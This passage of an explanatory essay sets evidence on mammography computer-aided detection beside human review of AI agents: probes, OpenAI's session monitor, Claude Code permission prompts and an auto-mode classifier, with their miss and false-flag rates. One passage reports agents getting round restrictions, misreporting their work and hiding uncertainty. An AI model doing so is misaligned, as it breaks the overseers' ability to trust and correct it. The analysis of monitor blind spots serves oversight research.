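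The software made about two wrong marks per case, or roughly 470 on the normal cases. If each of the nine extra recalls came from a single mark, the radiologists acted on about 2% of the wrong marks. This still increased recalls by 12%, because there were far more wrong marks than recalls.

For the cancers, an increase from 58% to 64% is about four more out of 66. If those four were the 29% of useful marks that the radiologists accepted, the software had marked about 14 cancers that they had missed, and they rejected about ten of those marks.

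The radiologists could tell correct marks from wrong ones fairly well, and were perhaps 15 times as likely to act on a correct one. But they started with hundreds of wrong marks and about 14 useful ones, and ended up with nine more false recalls and four more cancers detected. Their combined score for detecting and locating cancers rose from 0.641 to 0.659, a gain that could be due to chance. Much of CAD's effect may have been to make them slightly more willing to recall any patient.

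*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* also reports both gains and losses. The study's 19 radiologists found the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it, but their recall rate for cancer-free cases rose by seven percentage points. They caught a cancer in 58 more readings and made a false recall in 118 more, or about two extra false recalls for each extra detection.

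That ratio of extra false recalls to extra cancers detected depends on the test set, in which about one woman in four developed cancer. If the same percentages applied to ordinary screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, there would be about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer detected.

The analysis also made some increase in recalls almost inevitable. The researchers assumed that CAD could only add recalls, so they kept every recall from the first reading and added any new ones at places the software had marked. Radiologists often change their minds when they reread a mammogram, even without CAD. With nearly three marks on each case, some of those changes would have fallen on a marked place by chance, and the analysis counted them as effects of CAD.

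Marks can also change what a radiologist thinks of a place she has already noticed. Eugenio Alberdi, then at City University London, and colleagues extracted 5,839 separate reports of suspicious places from the notes of 50 readers who had judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker. AuntMinnieEurope reported in 2008 that a mark made readers more suspicious of the marked area, although it was only supposed to make them look there. When Alberdi presented this as an unintended effect, a radiologist in the audience objected that CAD is meant to do exactly that.

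Alberdi also found that in 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked a place other than the tumour as the reason. A study that counts only recalls would score these as successes. An AI reviewer could make a similar mistake by reporting a bad transcript because of a harmless passage that a detector had highlighted.

### When more of the flags are right

Readers don't treat every system as they treated older CAD. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings. The share they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

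Radiologists rejected 12% of this system's flags, far below the 97.4% rejection rate for CAD marks. The tasks also differ, because doctors usually order these scans for patients they already suspect of having a clot, so p is much higher than in screening. The lower rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped questioning its flags, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

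People may also keep discounting a machine's flags after the flags have become good. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial with 54,991 women in which a panel discussed any mammogram that a radiologist or the software had flagged. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Among the women recalled, however, 22% of those flagged by the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

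A panel that is stricter with the software will recall only the software's most convincing cases, which pushes up the 22%. Multiplying the two rates avoids this problem. The panel's recalls found about ten cancers per 1,000 flags from the software alone and about five per 1,000 from a lone radiologist, even though the panel acted on the software's flags a third as often.

### Missing things because they are rare

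People also miss a target more often when it seldom appears, whether or not a machine is helping them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and first established it with volunteers searching for objects on a screen. Volunteers who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. They usually raise fewer false alarms too.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under invented names to the routine screening at a Boston hospital, where 14 radiologists read them without knowing. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, up from about 0.3%. Nine months after the last insertion, six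 of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven in the laboratory, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the cancers had clearly been visible.

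The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence, because the radiologists there knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, people should try harder when the patients appear to be real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. This is reasonable, although a radiologist in a study might also call anything doubtful a cancer because a false alarm would harm no one. No one could run the cleaner experiment of raising prevalence in the clinic, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

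The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers even though they had CAD marks available on these images. The paper doesn't separate marked cancers from unmarked ones, so we can't tell how much the marks helped.

For a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts, the relevant prevalence is the share of those transcripts that are bad, which is the detector's PPV. In the example with f = 1%, only one in about 1,100 is bad, so misconduct is several times rarer among flagged transcripts than cancer is in breast screening. With f = 0.01%, one in 12 is bad. If the prevalence effect carries over from images to transcripts, which is an inference, the reviewer at f = 1% would have more transcripts to read and would also miss a larger share of the bad ones.

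### How many alerts reach people at AI companies

OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the programming agents its own employees use. The monitor reads the agents' conversations, written reasoning and actions, but not their activations, and grades anything suspicious by severity within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026), it reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months. About 1,000 sessions produced moderate-severity alerts, which were sent to people, and none produced an alert of the highest severity.

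That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. It is also fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, so even if every alert had been false, the false-flag rate would be below the 0.01% in the stricter example. Running a large model over every session takes far more compute than running a probe, but it can evidently keep the number of alerts low.

Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system, and the published figures don't include how many of the others were real, so it is hard to say how many were worth a person's time. The tests do make bad cases less rare among those the reviewers see. Judging by the mammography experiment, that might help the reviewers stay alert, even if nobody planned the tests for this reason.

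The number of misses is also unknown. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, but employees tend to report obvious cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet give a reliable miss rate for real traffic.

The small number of alerts also depends on what OpenAI chooses to alert on. It describes getting round restrictions, misreporting what was done, and hiding uncertainty as common kinds of misbehaviour, by which it means less than 1% of traffic. In tens of millions of sessions, even a tenth of 1% would be tens of thousands of cases. If people had to review all of those, p would be much higher and most flags might well be correct, but there would be far too many to read.

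### When people approve almost everything

Until August 2026, when Anthropic switched most of its subscription plans to an automated check, its programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The user, like a radiologist dismissing CAD marks, had to spot the rare request that mattered among many harmless ones. These requests were not flags, though, because no detector had picked them out as suspicious.

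*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported 97%. Most commands are safe and approving them is correct, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can object, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

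Anthropic tested their attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% among people who saw the dangerous command early in a session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

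Fatigue or habit probably explains part of the decline. But each person saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with its classifier. The 13.6% figure is still not reassuring, but it is weak evidence about how a trained reviewer whose whole job is to examine flags would perform.

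Like any other detector, the classifier trades false flags against misses. In Anthropic's March figures, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first has blocked, reduced the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, or about nine in a sample of 52.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise the PPV from about 1% to about 17%. A person reviewing the blocked actions would see far fewer false flags for each dangerous action, but more of the dangerous actions would go unblocked and never reach the reviewer.

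## Did computer-aided detection find more cancers in practice?

American clinics adopted CAD after laboratory tests and early clinical studies suggested that it could help radiologists find up to a fifth more cancers. Researchers later compared hundreds of thousands of ordinary screening mammograms read with and without it, and found little or no gain. Several of the later studies also found more false alarms with CAD.

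### How a reader study works

Cancers are too rare in screening for most experiments. At five cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year encounters about ten and may miss one or two. She would need decades of cases to show whether software was helping her.

Reader studies avoid this problem by using old mammograms whose outcomes are already known, with far more cancers among them than a clinic would see. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 31 of the 120 women had developed cancer. Nineteen radiologists read every case both with and without the software, which gave 589 readings of a cancer each way. The radiologist above would take almost 60 years to read that many cancers. Seventeen of the 19 caught more cancers with the software, and all 19 recalled more of the cancer-free cases. Because the same radiologists read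 the same images both times, differences between patients or between radiologists can't explain the change.

A reader study can still exaggerate how much the software would help in a clinic, because cancers are so common in the set that a mark is much more likely to be right. The software in that study correctly marked 16 cancers and falsely marked 73 healthy women. That is fewer than five false alarms for each correct mark, compared with about 136 in the earlier screening example. A radiologist who trusts the mark whenever she is unsure will do far better in the study than in the clinic.

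Radiologists may also act on doubtful marks more readily when they know they are in a study and no real patient is waiting for the result. The choice of cancers also affects how much the software appears to help. Nishikawa and colleagues used only cancers that a radiologist had missed in practice, which left many that the software could help readers find.

Radiologists seem to perform differently when they are being tested, but the evidence conflicts on whether they do better or worse. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed fewer cancers in the laboratory.

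Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, also found somewhat better performance under test conditions. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own old cases, meant to include ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed. The readers mostly agreed with their original decisions, and their sensitivity tended to be higher than before, though the difference could have been chance.

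Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier research did worse in tests than in the clinic partly because some of them had used CAD or extra images in the clinic but didn't have them in the test. But Soh and colleagues' design probably makes test performance look better relative to clinical performance. They chose as many missed cancers as caught ones, which set each reader's clinical sensitivity at about 50%, and most competent radiologists would do better than that on a second attempt.

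It is hard to know how much this distorts a study of CAD, because radiologists read both with and without the software in the laboratory. If being tested makes them equally worse at both, the difference between the two stays the same. The result is misleading only if testing changes how much the software helps, for instance because bored readers leave more cancers for it to find. Reader studies also don't always favor CAD. Lehman and colleagues mention a large one using digital mammograms in which the software had no effect.

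Some early claims for CAD went further than a reader study could support. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. That would mean catching 16 more of every 100 cancers, but only if radiologists accepted every correct mark and read as carefully as before.

### The early clinical studies

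In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published the best-known early study of CAD in a working clinic. According to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, one of two experienced radiologists in Plano, Texas, read each of 12,860 women's mammograms without the software's marks, then immediately looked again at the places it had marked.

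Screening found 49 cancers. The radiologist and the software both detected 32 of these, the radiologist alone detected nine, and the remaining eight were found only because the software marked them. CAD therefore raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, and all eight extra cancers were at an early stage. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which meant recalling about 150 more women, or 19 for each extra cancer.

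Another clinical study, *Screening mammograms* (2006), reported a smaller gain. In 21,349 mammograms, radiologists found 105 cancers without CAD and eight more with it, an increase of 7.6%.

These results come from real patients, so they avoid most of the problems of laboratory studies. But this way of counting can make CAD look helpful or useless, never harmful. The researchers credit the software with every cancer a radiologist finds on the second look, but they cannot count the cancers she misses because of it. If she reads less carefully the first time because she knows the marks are coming, some of the cancers she then finds with their help are ones she would have found without CAD.

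### Fenton's comparison and the objections to it

To detect that kind of harm, researchers have to compare radiologists who use CAD with radiologists who don't have it. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published such a comparison in April 2007. According to Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, it covered 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of them installed CAD during that time, with these results:

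| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 84% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Biopsies also rose by 19.7%. The fall in specificity was much too large to be due to chance, but the changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found could have been.

Nearly all screened women are healthy, so a three-point fall in specificity means about 30 more false recalls per 1,000 women. If the rise in sensitivity was real, CAD found about one extra cancer for every 5,000 women screened, along with about 150 extra false recalls. That is far more than the 19 recalls per extra cancer in Plano, but close to the 140 that the results of the reader study with 19 radiologists would imply for ordinary screening.

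Any gain may also have been mostly in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. It often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD is especially good at marking. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, so finding more of it was a benefit. Fenton replied that many of these growths might never be diagnosed in a woman's lifetime, or that regular mammography might catch them at an early invasive stage without CAD.

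Other critics objected to the study's design. Yee (2008) noted in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the 429,345 mammograms. That is about 30,000 mammograms and perhaps 150 cancers, too few to establish whether sensitivity rose by four points. The radiologists with CAD were also less experienced in mammography than the others, and their patients had a lower risk of cancer. These differences matter less in the table, which compares the seven facilities with their own earlier results.

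The critics' other main complaint was that the radiologists were still learning to use the marks. Fenton answered that the seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months made little difference, and that the effects did not fade with time. Fenton added that a learning period of 18 months would itself be important.

Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who had studied CAD, objected that the study did not show whether CAD found cancers while they were smaller. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reported that Fenton and colleagues returned to this question in 2011 with 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the mammograms came from 90 facilities and that the cancers were of similar size and stage with or without CAD.

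The share of healthy women recalled typically rose from 8.1% to 8.6% after a facility installed CAD, a much smaller increase than in the first study. The seven facilities in that study may have been unusual, or radiologists may have since become better at dismissing marks. The three-point fall in specificity it found seems a poor guide to CAD's effect elsewhere.

### Two more favourable studies

Matthew Gromet, who ran breast imaging at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, studied radiologists who knew CAD well. Until 2003, two radiologists at the practice had read each mammogram. After that, one radiologist read it with CAD. Gromet compared 231,221 mammograms from before and after the change, read by the same nine people. On average, they had used CAD for 13,201 mammograms, compared with 821 for the radiologists in Fenton's first study. Yee gives the results:

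| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers together | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

With CAD, the radiologists found only 2% more cancers per 1,000 women, and fewer cancers than two readers had found together. Yet compared with the first reader alone, CAD seems to raise sensitivity by nine points with hardly any extra recalls.

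Most of the apparent gain in sensitivity probably comes from how the study counted misses. In the earlier years, the second reader found cancers that the first had missed, and each of these lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. After the practice switched to CAD, it had no second reader, so a missed cancer counted against the first reader only if it was found during the follow-up period.

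The table supports this explanation. Dividing the cancers found by the sensitivity gives about 5.1 known cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading years and about 4.6 in the CAD years. If the true rate was 5.1 in both periods, sensitivity with CAD was about 83%, slightly better than the first reader's 81%. But the published figures can't rule out that fewer women had cancer in the later years.

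The trial described in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned women at random. Of every 30 women at three English centres, one had her mammogram read by two people, one by a single person with CAD, and 28 both ways. The trial enrolled 31,057 women, so the researchers could compare the two methods on a large number of the same mammograms. They may have kept the two small groups so that no reader could be sure someone else would catch a mistake.

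Among the women whose mammograms went through both procedures, double reading found 199 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. The readers using CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a difference of about 140 women.

The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it can't show directly that CAD improved anyone's reading. But a second reader usually raises cancer detection by 5% to 17%, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. If a single reader with CAD matched two readers, CAD probably helped. This is the best evidence for CAD, although the trial's readers were all experienced and each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

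Azavedo and colleagues reviewed the research for a Swedish government agency and were still not convinced. Only four studies met their criteria. They rated Gromet's study as low quality, partly because it used old records and the length of follow-up was unclear. They rated the British trial as moderate quality and warned that incomplete follow-up had probably inflated its estimates of sensitivity.

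In the trial, double reading and single reading with CAD both found the same 170 cancers. Double reading found another 29, and single reading with CAD found another 28. The researchers calculated sensitivity from the total of 227, which leaves out any cancer that both procedures missed. Azavedo and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was as good as two readers.

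CAD also offered Britain no obvious saving. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites an economic analysis in which equipment, training and extra assessments cost more than was saved by using one reader.

### Lehman's half a million mammograms

Lehman and colleagues had enough data to answer several of the objections to Fenton's work. They examined digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to identify which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

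| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| All cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between the women, Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD's effect on the cancer detection rate was between a 16% fall and a 15% rise. It is therefore very unlikely that the 20% increase in Plano describes American practice. But the 7.6% gain in *Screening mammograms* is well within the range, so CAD may have helped a little without the study detecting it.

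Critics could now hardly object that too few radiologists had used CAD. Lehman and colleagues also found no difference when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience is a much weaker explanation. They studied only digital mammograms, so the scanned films that earlier CAD systems had to analyse could not explain their results.

Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. These radiologists caught 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it, which addresses the objection that CAD users and non-users were different people.

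Lehman and colleagues express this difference as an odds ratio of 0.53. The odds here are the number of cancers caught for each one missed, which is about 8.6 without CAD (89.6% caught) and about five with it (83.3% caught). The ratio of the two is 0.58, and adjusting for differences between patients brings it to 0.53. Radiologists missed about 17 in 100 cancers with CAD and about 10 in 100 without it, so the odds ratio does not mean that they found half as many cancers with CAD.

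This is the most worrying result in the clinical record, and one of the least certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At five cancers per 1,000, those would include about 230 cancers, and the radiologists missed roughly two dozen of them. A handful more misses would have changed the result considerably. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

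Lehman and colleagues also didn't randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without CAD. Radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases, and the sites with CAD served different women. Non-Hispanic white women made up 83% of those screened with CAD but only 49% of those screened without it. The researchers adjusted for race, age and the time since the last mammogram in this comparison, but they could not adjust for every difference between clinics. They also didn't know whether each radiologist had read the whole mammogram before turning on the CAD marks, as the rules required.

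Their results make it hard to believe that older CAD brought American women a large benefit. A 2008 review of ten earlier studies, which Lehman and colleagues cite, similarly found that CAD significantly increased recalls but not the number of cancers found. These results don't show that CAD must fail, and newer software, which researchers have since tested in a large Swedish trial, may do better.

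### How a good detector can add so little

CAD could mark most of the cancers that radiologists missed, and yet radiologists with CAD found hardly any more. A simple sum shows how both can be true. Let M be the number of cancers that a radiologist would miss on her own, s the share of those that the software marks, and a the share of those marks that she accepts. Let L be the number of cancers that she would have found on her own but misses when she has the software. Then:

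extra cancers found = M × s × a − L

In the 2000 study, radiologists missed 21 of every 100 cancers (M = 21), and CAD could have cut those misses by 77% (s = 0.77). If radiologists accepted every useful mark and still found every cancer they would have found without CAD, they would find 16 more cancers per 100. But the radiologists in Nishikawa's study accepted only 29% of the marks on cancers they had missed. At that rate, the gain would be fewer than five.

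The radiologist would have found 79 of the 100 cancers without help. If she overlooks just 6% of those because she is relying on the marks, she misses almost five cancers, which cancels the rest of the software's benefit. These figures come from different studies and different radiologists, so they can't explain exactly what happened in American clinics, but they do show why s alone is a poor forecast.

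### How CAD spread anyway

Medicare began to pay more for CAD in 2002, five years before Fenton's first results. The negative studies did little to slow CAD's spread. Ridley reported in *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* that its use in mammography for Medicare patients grew by 91% between 2004 and 2008.

*Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) surveyed random samples of American facilities. Among those with digital mammography, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The researchers had expected the evidence to discourage some facilities from using it.

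In a survey cited by *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, 55% of radiologists thought CAD improved cancer detection, while 74% thought double reading did. But Gromet told Yee that most practices could not afford a second reader or find enough people to do the work. CAD, by contrast, earned clinics a fee each time they used it, whether or not it found anything. Lehman and colleagues put Medicare's payment at about $7 per examination and many private insurers' at more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

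Separate payment for CAD ended gradually, although UCLA Health gives 2018 as the year Medicare stopped paying for it. Aubry and Verhovshek (2017) explain in *Billing and Coding* that the code book used by most private insurers replaced its old mammography codes in 2017 with codes that covered the examination "including CAD when performed". Medicare's own codes already had this wording. Medicare then moved to the new shared codes on 1 January 2018, according to a notice from HHS, the US health department. Clinics could still use CAD, but they could no longer bill for it separately.

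Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, two American medical researchers, argued in 2022 that insurers risk repeating the mistake with newer AI. According to AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*, they warned that a company can still win FDA clearance for a product by running a small reader study and showing that the product is no worse than existing technology, including CAD. A new system could therefore be cleared by matching one that had never clearly helped patients. Elmore and Lee want insurers to make payment depend on evidence from ordinary clinics, including whether fewer cancers appear between screenings.

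### What a probe's benchmark score leaves out

Tools that flag model internals are now at roughly the stage CAD had reached in 2000, when most of the evidence came from tests of the software itself. If radiology's experience carries over, a probe's high benchmark score is probably a poor guide to how many more bad transcripts its users will catch.

In the sum above, a benchmark helps estimate only s, and the estimate may be too high. The benchmark measures the share of all bad transcripts that the probe flags, whereas s is the share it flags among those a reviewer would otherwise miss. Those transcripts could be harder for the probe too, just as faint cancers were harder for CAD. A probe that catches 90% of bad transcripts would add little if the reviewer could already recognise the same 90% by reading them.

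The sum looks better for a company that has far more transcripts than its staff could read. A radiologist reads every screening mammogram, with or without CAD, but without a detector most transcripts would have no human reader. M would then include almost every bad transcript, and L would be close to zero because there would be few unaided catches to lose. A modest probe could help a great deal there, provided that reviewers recognised the bad transcripts it flagged. That depends on a, which testing the probe alone does not measure.

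## What do readers miss when the detector stays silent?

In the previous section's sum, L was the number of cancers a radiologist would have found on her own but misses when using the software. L is hard to measure because an ordinary set of mammograms contains few cancers that a radiologist can see but the software can't. Researchers have therefore built test sets around the software's failures.

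### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker. The marks made no significant difference to the readers' average performance, but the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to study separately. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an early follow-up experiment with 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked only 10 of these cancers. It had marked only the wrong places in 11 others and nothing in the remaining nine.

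Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with the software's output. Nobody told them that the software would miss far more cancers than before. They caught 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using CAD in the trial had averaged 76%. To check whether the drop came from harder cases, the researchers gave the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
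|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks, at 25 percentage points. Six of the 30 cancers probably did not show on the films, judging by the opinions of six experienced readers who re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was. Excluding those six cancers, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

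Some of this gap may come from differences between the two groups. The readers without CAD also did better on the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped the other group if it had any effect. They also recalled slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more willing to recall. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. If the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers reflects the groups, the missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points. They would account for fewer if the correct marks helped the readers with CAD, because the difference between the groups would then be larger than nine points.

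A study led by Stephen Taplin avoided this problem by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year. The radiologists' sensitivity for cancers the software marked was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. Their sensitivity for cancers it didn't mark fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it.

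Seven points is much less than 25, but it is the more trustworthy estimate of how older CAD affected its users. It is also consistent with Lehman and colleagues' finding that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD missed more cancers with it.

### Why a missing mark reassures

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. A reader who sees no marks may relax and stop searching before she has covered the whole image. Or she may notice something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it, which breaks the rule against dropping an unmarked finding.

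The readers' behaviour in the original trial supports the second explanation. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman when judging without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they judged her again with CAD. They showed no such pattern for women with cancer.

Relying on a missing mark can be reasonable. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 women with older CAD, about 358 healthy women and, on average, at most 0.3 women with cancer would have no marks. The chance of cancer is therefore less than one in 1,000 for women with no marks, compared with five in 1,000 for all women screened. A mark changes the chance by less, so the absence of marks can be more informative than their presence, as Alberdi and colleagues suggest.

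But older CAD was much worse at marking cancers that had left only faint signs. A missing mark is therefore much less reassuring when a sign is faint, which is when a radiologist is most likely to want reassurance.

Readers may also fail to notice that the software has become less reliable. On the new set, CAD failed to mark two thirds of the cancers, about twice the proportion in the trial. Ten of the 20 readers who had used it on that set returned a questionnaire. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five said the marks had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

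### Where people look

In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) tested whether marks draw attention away from the rest of the image. They used 120 mammograms containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcium specks. They set the marks to cover either 90% or 50% of these abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. One radiologist ignored every marked place and reported only abnormalities found elsewhere.

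The radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities when the images had no marks. When the images had marks, the radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the abnormalities in unmarked areas. Those abnormalities may have been harder to find than average, which would account for part of the gap. But the radiologist also missed more of them when there were two false marks per image instead of 0.5. Difficulty doesn't explain that increase, because false marks elsewhere don't make an abnormality fainter.

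One reader's results would be weak evidence alone, but Bin Zheng had led a similar experiment with seven radiologists, published in 2001, which also found that less accurate marks led to more misses in unmarked areas. This complicates the choice of threshold, because a lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds false marks, which may make the remaining unmarked cancers easier to miss.

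Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe asked volunteers to search for targets in artificial images. Those given marks to help them looked at less of each image than those without. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists using a modern system similarly spent more time on the places it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

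Jessie Gommers, who led that study at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, sees the change as a useful way to prioritise. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with the AI, and their sensitivity did not differ. A narrower search may do little harm when the software marks nearly everything that matters, but it does harm when the software leaves more unmarked.

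### No message, or "Cancer Absent"

Some systems recommend recall or no recall without marking the image, so they don't draw the reader's eye to one spot or cover breast tissue with a symbol. Patterson and Kunar asked whether people would still rely too much on such a system, and whether its wording mattered.

The researchers ran four experiments, each with different volunteers, who were not medical experts and took part for course credit. The volunteers practised on 20 images and had to get at least 70% right before continuing. Each then judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had inserted digitally. The simulated aid was right about 67% of the time. It detected 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly reported cancer on 90 of the 270 normal images. The volunteers knew that it would sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

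| Experiment | Volunteers | Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, the volunteers missed more of the cancers the aid had not recognised than of those it had. They also raised more false alarms on normal images when the aid reported cancer. So taking the marks off the image did not stop people from relying on the aid.

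Putting a message on every image, as experiments 3 and 4 did, led volunteers to miss more cancers than those in experiments 1 and 2. It also widened the gap between recognised and unrecognised cancers, and it did not reduce false alarms.

The effect of the wording is harder to interpret. Patterson and Kunar tried "likely" partly because earlier experiments had found that people searched more thoroughly when told that an aid could make mistakes. The gap did shrink with this wording, but partly because volunteers in experiment 2 missed more cancers when the aid correctly reported "Cancer Likely" than when it gave no message. The researchers could not explain these extra misses, which did not occur in experiment 4. Volunteers in experiment 1 missed the fewest cancers overall, so the researchers recommend trying its design in clinics, with a definite message shown only when the system suspects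 cancer.

No group worked without the aid, so the benefit of correct messages could explain the gap between recognised and unrecognised cancers, even if missing messages did no harm. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier experiments that did include unaided searches, such as Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), as evidence that people miss more cancers when a mark is missing or misplaced than when they have no aid.

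The experiments can be compared with each other without an unaided group, because the images and the aid's accuracy were the same throughout. The comparison suggests that an explicit all-clear is worse than no message, at least for beginners when one image in ten shows cancer.

### A modern system and 14 missed cancers

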